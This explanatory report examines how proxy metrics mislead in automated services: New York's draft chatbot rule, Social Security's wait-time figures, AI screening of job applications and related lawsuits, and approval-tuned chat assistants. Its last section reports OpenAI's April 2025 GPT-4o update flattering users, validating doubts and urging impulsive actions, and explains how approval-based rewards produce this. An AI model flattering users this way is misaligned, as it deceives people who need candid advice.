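The count of returning customers is harder to manipulate because it depends on what customers do after the contact ends. In the example, 250 contacts originally ended with the bot without being solved, and hiding the button raised that to 340. If half of those customers try again within 72 hours, returns rise from 125 to 170, which would give an inspector good reason to ask what had changed.

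The same count can fall while service gets worse. If the hidden button discourages people and only 35% of the 340 come back, there are 119 returns, fewer than the original 125. The count leaves out people who gave up for good, as well as a customer who waits five days for a promised refund before complaining again. It also includes some returns that have nothing to do with failure, since a customer who tracked a parcel on Monday may want to change her address on Wednesday.

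Comparing the two counts helps, because a company that reports more resolved contacts and also more repeat contacts is probably overstating the first number. Splitting both counts by type of problem would help more, since Gartner's figures suggest that billing disputes could be going badly while product returns and cancellations keep the totals looking good.

Neither count measures what happens to the customer after she leaves the bot. According to a summary on Brinsa's site, Chatbots Behaving Badly, the required logs show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether the person then corrected the charge or returned the call. A company could meet its duty to offer a route to staff by hiring people who can't issue refunds. In the example, staff resolved about 93% of the contacts they received. If they could resolve only half, making it easier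 to reach them would help customers much less.

### Objections from business

The obvious objection to making staff easy to reach is cost. In its analysis of AB 1609, the California Legislature accepts that chatbots are cheaper for businesses, even as it criticises them for trapping customers in loops. If pressing 0 is easy, some people will press it for questions the bot could have answered in seconds, and customers with a disputed bill will wait longer. The objection is fair, since in the example even 100 extra calls a month would increase staff's work by a third. The draft partly answers it by allowing a callback or a contact form when the queue is too long, so a small shop would not need someone at the phone all night.

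Disclosure may also reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the bot didn't identify itself, it sold as well as proficient workers did. When it said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. A customer with a billing problem can't walk away as easily as someone receiving a sales call, so the result is limited support for a company that argues disclosure makes people reject a service that would have suited them. The result also supports disclosure, since it suggests that many of the buyers would have cared that they weren't told.

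It is also unclear what "reasonable" means. The draft requires help in a "reasonable and timely manner" and forbids sending people to the wrong menus "unreasonably". A company can't easily build software to meet a standard that depends on an inspector's judgement. But a fixed limit, such as two failed answers, would give companies a new number to aim at. They could meet it with a bot that transferred people after two failures to a queue that nobody staffed.

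### Where the proposal stands

The rule is not yet in force. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and is accepting written comments until 18 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). WilmerHale, which advises companies, has encouraged them to comment before the department settles the wording.

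The customer-service rule would take effect in late April 2027 if it moved at the same pace as the department's rule on cancelling subscriptions. The department published that proposal on 25 March, adopted it largely unchanged on 10 July and brought it into effect on 1 October, according to National Law Review's *NYC Finalizes Click-to-Cancel and Hotel Junk Fees Rules* (2026). The customer-service rule could easily take longer. According to Sundaram, Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, told reporters that the date would depend on how many comments arrived, and that companies would then get a transition period.

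The European Union instead requires businesses to be reachable. Under its Consumer Rights Directive, a trader selling at a distance must give customers a phone number and an email address that let them contact it quickly and communicate efficiently. In a 2019 case about Amazon, decided under an earlier version of the directive, the EU's highest court held that a trader did not have to set up a phone line specially if it offered another direct and efficient means of contact. A newer directive on financial services sold at a distance lets a customer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before she signs a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. That gives a borrower in the EU a clearer right to a person than New York's draft would, but it doesn't cover someone disputing a phone bill.

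## The US Social Security telephone line and its waiting-time figure

The US Social Security Administration publishes how long its callers wait for help, which companies seldom do. It pays benefits to about 75 million people, and its national 800 number received 93.5 million calls in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Scotty Davis, a 66-year-old from Maine, made at least six of them. He had applied online for retirement benefits in April, and by late July nobody had approved his application. Luhby's *Social Security says agents answer the toll-free phone line in 8 minutes* describes how he spent about six hours on the phone, repeatedly gave up while on hold, and once asked for a callback that never came. In August he went to a local office, where a worker fixed the problem within five minutes.

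A caller like Davis needs a correct answer or a completed transaction, after a wait he can bear. The agency judges the line largely by its average speed of answer, which it defines as the average time callers actively wait on hold before speaking to an employee. Reducing that figure was already a goal in the agency's strategic plan for 2022–2026, before Frank Bisignano became commissioner in May 2025.

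### How the agency calculates the figure

In July 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to audit the phone figures. The resulting report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), explains how the agency calculates waiting times. A caller who asks to speak to a person joins a queue. If her estimated wait is over five minutes, she can hang up, keep her place and have the agency call her back. If she accepts the first callback offer, the agency records her wait as zero, however long the callback takes.

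The average leaves out callers who hang up, get a busy signal, or deal only with the automated system. It also leaves out callbacks that never happen. The agency cancels any callback it hasn't made by the end of the day, which may be what happened to Davis.

Let *p* be the share of callers whom staff serve by callback, *B* their average wait for it, and *H* the average wait of those who stay on hold. Leaving aside people who hold for a while and then accept a callback,

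average speed of answer = (1 − p)H

average total wait = (1 − p)H + pB.

Suppose callers who stay on hold wait 60 minutes and those who choose a callback wait 110, but callbacks count as zero minutes in the average speed of answer. If half of the callers choose callbacks, the average speed of answer is 30 minutes and the average total wait is 85. If three-quarters choose them, the average speed of answer falls to 15 minutes, while the average total wait rises to 97.5. The agency could halve its published figure this way without helping anyone sooner. In fiscal 2025, staff called back 23.8 million callers and answered 9.3 million who had stayed on hold, so about 72% of the callers they served had received callbacks.

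There is a reasonable case for treating callbacks differently from time on hold, since an hour spent cooking dinner is much easier than an hour of hold music. Average speed of answer is also a fair measure of how long people are stuck on the line. But a caller who is called back still has to wait for her answer. The agency doesn't tell her how long the callback will take, and someone who works on a shop floor may not be able to pick up when it comes.

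### Waiting times in 2025

In June 2025 the average speed of answer was 13.3 minutes. Callers who stayed on hold until an employee answered waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. The table gives figures in minutes for four other months. The hold and callback times for July come from Luhby and the rest from the audit. The last column is an estimate from the formulas above, with the share of callbacks calculated from the gap between the first two figures.

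| Month | Average speed of answer | Wait on hold | Wait for a callback | Estimated total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 12.7 | 51 | 109 | 95 |
| January 2025 | 29.7 | 100 | 152 | 137 |
| July 2025 | 7.5 | 22 | 59 | 46 |
| September 2025 | 7.0 | 19 | 62 | 46 |

Every measure improved greatly after January. The published figure fell by about three-quarters and the estimated total wait by two-thirds, so the published figure was roughly right about the size of the improvement. But it was badly wrong about how long a caller should expect to wait.

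Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff made 51 calls to the line between 12 and 20 June, according to Common Dreams. Her office reported that more than half of the calls never reached a person and that the average wait for the rest was 102 minutes. That average comes from at most 25 calls, so the audit's 64.5 minutes is a better estimate for the month. Her staff may also have stayed on the line longer than most people would. Ordinary callers who gave up did so after 22 to 38 minutes on average, depending on the month, and the official hold time excludes them.

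About 25 million calls in fiscal 2025 ended without any service. Some people, like Davis, account for several of those calls, so fewer than 25 million people went without help. The number of calls abandoned in the queue fell from 3.4 million in January to 911,000 in September.

### The automated system and its chatbot

Automation handled 34.7 million calls in fiscal 2025, or 37% of the total, slightly more than staff did. Callers can use it to confirm their benefits, check a claim or order a replacement Medicare card. The phone system that the agency adopted in August 2024 also has a chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation is probably the best service for someone who wants a new card, since it works at any hour and takes a few minutes. But Davis already knew that his application was waiting for approval, and he needed somebody to find out why.

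Nobody has published good evidence on how many callers who used the automated system got what they needed. The agency offers a survey after calls with employees, and 87% of those who answered said the first contact had resolved their issue. It does not offer the survey to people who dealt only with the automated system. They can leave feedback on the agency's website, but the form covers every kind of service. The audit reports that 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system between May and September 2025 before completing a task or giving a response. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated calls, so it could check a sample against what the callers had asked for.

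Without such a check, "handled by automation" is close to a containment rate. The agency has gone further in some of its statements. *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements* credits technology with allowing "90 percent of calls to now be resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". In the audit's figures for the year, automated calls and callbacks make up 86% of calls served, but only 63% of calls received. A callback also only connects the caller to an employee, who may or may not resolve the problem.

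The growth of automation is uncertain too. According to the audit, the automated system handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million in fiscal 2025. But the Social Security Administration later told Senator Collins that 6.7 million callers used self-service in the first seven months of fiscal 2024, or nearly a million a month. Until April 2025 the agency also counted the system's responses instead of calls, so a person who asked about a lost card and then about office hours could be counted twice. The claim that the line served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025 depends partly on these numbers.

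The agency judges the whole phone line, including the chatbot, by figures that don't record whether callers handled by automation got help. This problem is clearer than the agency's intent, since none of the evidence here shows that it designed the chatbot to lower the average speed of answer.

### An accurate figure and a deleted one

The auditors recalculated the monthly figures from the phone system's data and concluded that the published figures were accurate. Fox News reported that the audit made no recommendations. Bisignano said the results came "as no surprise". In its press release *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the Social Security Administration announced that the "average wait time" had fallen from 30 minutes in January to 7 in September.

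The agency had calculated its average speed of answer correctly but mislabeled it as the average wait. Recalculating a number tests the arithmetic and the data, but not construct validity, which is whether the number measures what it is supposed to measure. Similarly, the hospital's risk score could predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness. The agency had made the same substitution in August 2025, when Social Security Administration's *Social Security Delivers Faster Service to More People* (2025) reported that average waits "for those who need an agent" had dropped to 8 minutes. In July, people on hold had waited 22 minutes on average, and people who chose callbacks had waited 59.

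The public could once check this on the agency's website, which listed average waits on hold and for a callback in March 2025 and showed live waiting times by June. Kornfield and Natanson (2025) reported in June that the agency had taken the live data down. Bisignano later told a House panel that he didn't want to discourage people from calling. Seeing a two-hour wait might well put people off, but it could also help them choose a better time to call. When CNN rang the line over several days that August, the stated hold time was 3 minutes just after opening and between 40 and 90 minutes at other times of day. Callers still hear an estimated hold time once they are in the queue.

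An unpublished draft of the audit included a better measure. Rein and Kornfield (2026), in *Under Trump, government watchdogs losing their independence*, reported in the Washington Post that the draft gave the "total wait time", the overall time callers took to reach an employee. It averaged between 46 minutes and more than two hours in 2025. According to the document's revision history, somebody deleted the figure after the agency had reviewed the draft. Neither the agency nor the inspector general's office answered the newspaper's questions about the report.

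Agencies normally get to comment on draft audits, and the revision history, as the Post describes it, doesn't show why the figure was removed. The auditors may have had a technical objection to it, but the underlying numbers don't seem to have been the problem, because the final report still includes the waits on hold and for callbacks. The estimates in the table above use little more than those published figures and range from 46 to 137 minutes, as in the draft. The deletion removed the one number that a caller could have compared directly with the agency's 7 minutes.

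### Better service in fiscal 2026

The agency's results have improved since the audit. Its average speed of answer for fiscal 2026 was 5.6 minutes, down from 28 in fiscal 2024, and callers got no busy signals in the last six months of the year, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). In March 2025, the busy rate had been 29.4%. Between October 2025 and April 2026, staff on the 800 number served 22.9 million callers, up from 16.3 million in the same months two years earlier, and the answer rate rose from 55% to 75%. These large gains don't depend on how the agency counts callbacks.

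The agency says call routing and voice automation handled 40% of calls in fiscal 2026, but the figures it sent to Senator Collins show that self-service accounted for 27% of the calls received up to April. The 40% figure may include calls that software only directed to the right queue.

The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July and called it a 98% reduction from 34 minutes in fiscal 2024. The 34 minutes was the average for only October to April of that year. The mistake makes little difference, since the July 2024 figure was 24 minutes and a drop from 24 to 0.6 is still more than 97%.

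An average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes could mean that staff answer nearly everybody within a minute, or that 95% of callers accept a callback straight away and the rest hold for 12 minutes. The first is more plausible than it would have been a year earlier, because the agency offers callbacks only when the expected wait is over five minutes, and a line that answers quickly would rarely offer them. But the agency's announcement gives no callback time, and past callback times are a reason for caution. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found in internal data that callbacks were still taking an hour or longer around the turn of the year, when the average speed of answer had been under 10 minutes for months.

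The busy rate has a similar weakness. The old phone system could hold about 12,000 calls before people began to hear a busy signal, while some queues on the new one can hold up to 40,000. A bigger queue means fewer busy signals even if nobody answers any faster. For a caller, waiting two hours may not be much better than being told to ring back later.

Some of the improvement also came from moving staff. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the 800 number, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. The auditors did not examine the effect on the field offices. The agency told CNN that service there was "relatively unchanged", but a union leader in New York said that claims specialists were also having to cover the front desk.

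The figures sent to Senator Collins allow a partial check on the 800 number's results because they also cover calls made directly to field offices. Staff answering those calls served 11.8 million callers between October 2025 and April 2026, down from 14.7 million two years before. Across both kinds of call, staff served about 12% more callers, compared with 40% more on the 800 number alone. The average wait for visitors to field offices fell from 30 minutes to 21. For disability claimants, the average time to an initial decision fell from 230 days to 195, but only 66% of disability appointments in December were within 28 days, down from nearly 90% earlier in 2025.

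## Job applications screened to reduce the number people read

A large company may receive 200 applications for one vacancy. Suppose one comes from a bookkeeper who worked for a building firm for eight years and then spent three years looking after her father. She needs the company to weigh her relevant experience against the job's requirements before it rejects her. She can't need the job itself, since only one of the 200 applicants can have it. The company also wants to weigh her experience, but it wants to fill the post quickly and reduce the time its recruiters spend reading too. If it judges its screening software by how many applications nobody has to open, it will count her unread application as a saving.

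### From application to rejection

Screening software usually works in stages. A parser turns each CV into fields such as job title, dates and degree. The software then rejects anyone who gives a disqualifying answer to a knockout question, such as "no" to "Do you have a forklift licence?" A ranking model scores the remaining applicants, and the employer sets a cut-off, which may be a minimum score or the number of applications its recruiters have time to read. The recruiters read the applications above the cut-off and decide whom to interview.

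Screening could eliminate the bookkeeper at any stage. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes a Fortune 500 company whose software reduced applications to a fixed set of fields, so recruiters generally didn't see cover letters. She would have explained the three-year gap in hers. A knockout question about recent experience would reject her if she answered honestly, but not someone who exaggerated. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews, cites research in which 60% of job seekers admitted to claiming in-demand skills they lacked. And if recruiters read only the top 20 applications, they won't read hers if it ranks 21st, even if the ranking is fair.

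Employers were filtering applications long before today's language models. In *Hidden Workers* (2021), Fuller and colleagues surveyed employers in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that 94% used automated tools to filter or rank candidates. Most employers (88%) agreed that the process rejected qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because they didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. The survey is too old to show how good current tools are, but it shows that employers knew about the problem and kept the filters.

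Having a person read every application would not obviously be better. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters hiring software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. At that speed, a recruiter could read all 200 applications in an hour and 43 minutes, while spending five minutes on each would take almost 17 hours. The bookkeeper doesn't need a human reader as such, and a good model might well treat her experience more fairly than a tired recruiter who spends half a minute on her CV.

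### What the score predicts

One option for the ranking model's target variable is resemblance to people the company has already hired. According to *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), an article by the law firm Fox Rothschild about a suit against the hiring software company Eightfold, Eightfold's scoring includes "culture and company similarity" and comparisons with high-performing employees. If everyone in the accounts department came straight from university, the bookkeeper would score badly on resemblance however well she keeps accounts. Li and colleagues mention an audit of one CV-screening model which found that the two factors most in an applicant's favour were being called Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

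Another option is to predict recruiters' past choices. This is convenient for a vendor because recruiters made a decision about every past applicant, so the model can learn from all of them. But the model learns the recruiters' mistakes along with their good judgement. Some vendors predict who would be a successful hire but record everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. This has much the same flaw, since it treats anyone whose CV a recruiter skimmed and rejected as unable to do the job.

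Later job performance is much closer to what both the employer and a qualified applicant want, but data on it are scarce. Li and colleagues had nearly 49,000 applicants in their training data but performance ratings for only 296 of them. Managers' ratings can also be biased.

The buyer may never look at how well the tool predicts any of these. According to Li and colleagues, organisations often say they hope such tools will help them identify qualified candidates efficiently and fill vacancies faster. The number of applications read per vacancy is easy to check, but it does not measure whether applicants were qualified. A stricter cut-off would reduce it even if the scores were random.

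### Mistakes that leave no record

If the company reads only its top 20 applications, its records won't show whether any of the 180 unread applicants would have done better than the person it hires. If that person does well, the manager may still conclude that the software works.

A rejected applicant never does the job, so the employer has no performance to compare with her score. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. Outcomes exist only for the people the system let through, so its mistakes about everyone else stay hidden. The hospital's ranking of patients by cost was easier to check because the patients it passed over still had blood tests and diagnoses there.

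A mistake of this kind can also perpetuate itself. Suppose that a quarter of applicants from small building firms would get the job if interviewed, the same share as for everyone else. The company has interviewed four of them and, by bad luck, hired none. The chance of that is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. A model trained on those four cases may give all such applicants a very low score, so the company stops interviewing them and never collects the results that would correct the score. If the company had instead hired all four, the model would recommend more applicants like them, and after a few dozen interviews the company would see that they were no more likely to get the job than anyone else.

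### An algorithm that interviews people it is unsure about

Li and colleagues tested a way to avoid this problem. They used 88,666 applications made to the Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019, for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. Recruiters had rejected about 95% of the applicants after looking at their CVs. The researchers trained two models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated which of the 39,947 later applicants each model would have selected for the same number of interviews as the recruiters gave.

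Both models predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, meaning that the company would make an offer and the applicant would accept it. The conventional model picked the applicants with the highest predictions. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = p + 1.96 × B.

Here *p* is the predicted chance of a hire, and *B* is larger when the applicant is less like the people in the training data. The score is an optimistic estimate of the applicant's chances, given how little data there is on people like her.

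In a simplified version, each applicant's score is the predicted chance of being hired plus twice the standard error. Suppose the model predicts 30% for graduates of a well-known university, based on 500 past interviews. The standard error is about 2 points, so they score 34. For people with the bookkeeper's background it predicts 25%, but from only 20 interviews, with a standard error of nearly 10 points. They score 44, so she gets an interview. If the company interviews 100 more people like her and still hires a quarter of them, the standard error falls to about 4 points and their score to about 33. The advantage goes to people the company knows little about, and it disappears if they turn out to be no better than predicted.

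| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share hired if interviewed | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models chose applicants who were about three times as likely to be hired as the recruiters' choices. The conventional model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen, while the exploring model more than doubled it, with a slightly lower hiring rate. The comparison was fairly demanding because the researchers updated both models after every 100 applicants, whereas companies commonly train a model once and keep using it.

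The hiring rates in the bottom row are estimates, because the company had never interviewed most of the people the models selected. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from similar applicants who did get interviews. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted something in the CVs that was missing from the models' data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters were good at picking applicants, the few people a strict recruiter let through should have done better in interviews than those a lenient recruiter let through, but they did no better.

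The researchers ran the study on old records, so nobody got an interview because of it. Both models could learn only from applicants they had selected and the company had interviewed. The main versions used race and gender as inputs, which raises legal questions. Without those inputs, 14% of the applicants the exploring model selected were Black or Hispanic, still higher than the recruiters' figure.

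The models predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed, which measures the company's approval rather than the applicant's ability to do the job. The limited performance data is mildly reassuring. Among 180 employees with ratings, those recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get the top rating. Higher model scores went with slightly better ratings, though mostly not by enough to rule out chance.

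So an employer can learn about the people its screening would reject. Building an exploring model is one way, but interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off is much simpler.

### Language models that read CVs

A large language model can compare a CV with a job description without learning from the company's past hires. This should help the bookkeeper, because the model can treat "did the books for a builder" as experience of accounts, even if the advertisement uses different words.

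The score may also depend on how she writes her CV. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models favoured CVs they had written over ones written by people, even when the content was of similar quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. The effect may well differ in size in newer models, but where it exists, the score partly measures which software an applicant used, which is irrelevant to keeping accounts.

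An applicant's natural response is to let a model write the CV. That could remove the disadvantage, but the model may add false claims. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, describes experiments by Takano in which instructions to the model and checks by people each reduced unsupported claims in CVs, though some subtle errors remained after both. Making applications easier probably also increases their number, which gives employers another reason to raise the cut-off.

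Many people would want a human to check the rejections. The same review reports two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which applicants thought better of an organisation if a manager reviewed their case after an AI rejected them. Their opinion could improve even if the manager never changed a decision, so an employer should count how many rejections are reversed before assuming that the reviews help applicants.

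### When AI conducts the interview

The strongest evidence that AI can help job applicants comes from using it to gather more information about them. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with about 70,000 people applying for real jobs. The recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions was filling entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). After an initial screening, applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or to the AI. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions after evaluating the interviews and applicants' scores on a standardised test.

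Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that job starts rose by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%. Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. These are relative increases, so 100 offers after human interviews correspond to about 112 after the same number of AI interviews. Job starts and 30-day employment were both measured as shares of all applicants. Since they rose by almost the same amount, more people were still employed after 30 days because more had started, and those who started after an AI interview were about as likely to last a month as those who started after a human one. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

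They attribute this result to the AI's consistency. In the transcripts, the AI kept to a clearer structure than human interviewers did while still responding to what each applicant said, and its interviews brought out more information relevant to the hiring decision. An applicant's chances therefore depended less on which interviewer she got, which is very close to what the bookkeeper needs.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, that applicants found the AI much less natural, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews. Even so, nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. A company that judged the tool by hours of reading saved might have dropped it because of the extra reviewing time, despite the better results.

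The experiment doesn't show that automated rejection works well. Everyone in it had already passed a screening, and people made the final decisions. PSG was also filling many similar jobs, so it could make more offers when more applicants did well. If there is only one vacancy, better interviews can change who gets it but not how many people are hired.

AI interviews could still help applicants whose CVs describe them badly. The company that Li and colleagues studied interviewed about 5% of its applicants. If AI made it affordable to interview half, the bookkeeper could explain her three years away and describe the accounts she kept. She would have a much better chance of showing what she can do than if the company used AI only to reduce the number of applications people read.

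Screening by AI interview takes up applicants' time. In the experiments in *Better Together*, the AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes, and only about a quarter of the people invited completed it. If a company invites 1,000 people and 250 take part for an average of 35 minutes, they spend about 146 hours in total, at almost no cost to the company. A human interview takes about as much of the employer's time as the applicant's, which discourages employers from interviewing people they have no intention of hiring, but AI interviews remove that restraint. Some of the 750 who don't take part will have lost interest in the job, but others won't have had a quiet half-hour for the interview.

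A company with 250 interviews to review may also be tempted to have software grade them. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms already assess recorded answers at many employers. If recruiters then watch only the highest-graded interviews, most applicants will have spent half an hour on an interview that no person watches, and the cut-off will only have moved to a later stage.

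### Mobley v. Workday

Two American lawsuits are testing what applicants can do about screening software. The older one is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, and three other applicants have since joined him as named plaintiffs. They allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, age, sex and disability. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), their theory is that the tools rely on biased training data or reproduce employers' earlier discrimination.

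The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. In May 2025 it let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, but the plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar" at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined that claim.

On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law to continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this law can make a vendor directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is also liable. The judge also let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can treat signs such as medical leave as a proxy for poor health. She dismissed another plaintiff's new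 race claim and the theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add them.

Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November. The company says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. One compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

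Workday may be right that the evidence is missing, but an applicant could hardly have collected it. She sees only a web form and later a rejection or no reply. Unless the employer tells her whether it had switched on a ranking feature, she can't know, let alone prove, that a substitution took place.

The company also points out that applicants describe rejection or silence both at the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence for either side. Suppose employers normally interview 5% of applicants and the software halves a woman's chances. Over 40 applications, she would get one interview on average instead of two. She would see mostly rejection and silence in both cases, so detecting the difference would require the employers' own figures.

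Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027. If software ranked the bookkeeper low because nobody on the staff had a career like hers, and did the same to people of every race, sex and age, a discrimination case would not help her even if the plaintiffs won. New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools would not help her either.

### The suit against Eightfold

The newer case is about secrecy. On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California court. The case has since moved to federal court. They rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that gives people ways to see and dispute the contents of reports that outside companies compile about them for lenders and employers.

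In their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from sources such as social media and uses it to score their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. They say employers typically review only high-scoring applicants and often discard the other applications unread. If so, the score acts as a cut-off, and applicants who fall below it may never have heard of Eightfold.

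In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it makes software for employers' internal use, which analyses information that applicants provide. On that view, it is not a credit bureau. This defence depends heavily on where the information comes from, which the two sides dispute. Fox Rothschild adds that the plaintiffs' argument gets stronger the further a tool goes beyond organising facts, such as job titles and dates, into judging a candidate's qualities. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) gives "team player" and "introvert" as examples of the labels at issue.

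The plaintiffs have lost some official support. Built In reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance in 2024 that the Act applied to algorithmic scores used in hiring, then withdrew it in 2025. A court can still find that the Act applies to these scores. In October 2026, Mills wrote in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the suit was still testing this question.

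A win would let applicants find mistakes in their reports and have them corrected. The bookkeeper could do this if the parser had recorded her eight years of experience as eight months. A win would help her much less if every fact were right and she had scored 1 out of 5 because she didn't resemble the people already working there. She could see the score and object to it, but the report would contain no error to correct.

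## Chat assistants and feeds tuned to approval and engagement

Unlike the bookkeeper whose application nobody opened, who had no influence on the employer's figures, people who use a chat assistant or a social media feed produce the vendor's figures themselves when they rate an answer, linger on a post or come back the next day. The vendor can therefore argue, with some justification, that it gives people what they choose.

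Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister because he left her birthday dinner early. He describes the evening to a chat assistant and asks whether he was in the wrong. He needs an outside view to help him decide whether to apologise. He also wants, but doesn't need, to hear that he was right. The assistant tells him he was right, so he clicks the thumbs-up. A week later he still hasn't rung his sister, but he returns to the assistant with another problem. The vendor can count both the click and the return visit as successes.

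### How ratings and return visits shape an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system scores them and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

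A thumbs-up applies only to an answer somebody has seen. To score new answers, a developer can train a second model to predict what users will like. Alternatively, the developer can train the assistant directly on the rated conversations.

The weight on each signal matters a great deal. Suppose a candid reply to the man scores 0.8 on everything except approval and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w*, the totals are

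candid = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The candid reply scores higher as long as *w* is below one-third. When *w* is 0.2, it scores 0.74 and the other reply scores 0.66. When *w* is 0.4, it scores 0.68 and the other scores 0.72. A developer who doesn't want flattery could still raise *w* above one-third by giving more weight to a signal that is often useful.

Return visits are usually used later, when a company chooses between versions of a model, because whether someone comes back tomorrow depends on too many things to be a good measure of one reply. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If it tests five versions and ships the one that brings the most people back, and flattery brings people back, it will tend to ship a flattering one, even if no reward signal in training favoured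 flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

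By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Raising *w* in the example above has the same effect. OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and neither explanation compares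 the update with a version trained without the extra signal, so the exact contribution of the clicks is uncertain.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, even though the company's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI put the test results ahead of their impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

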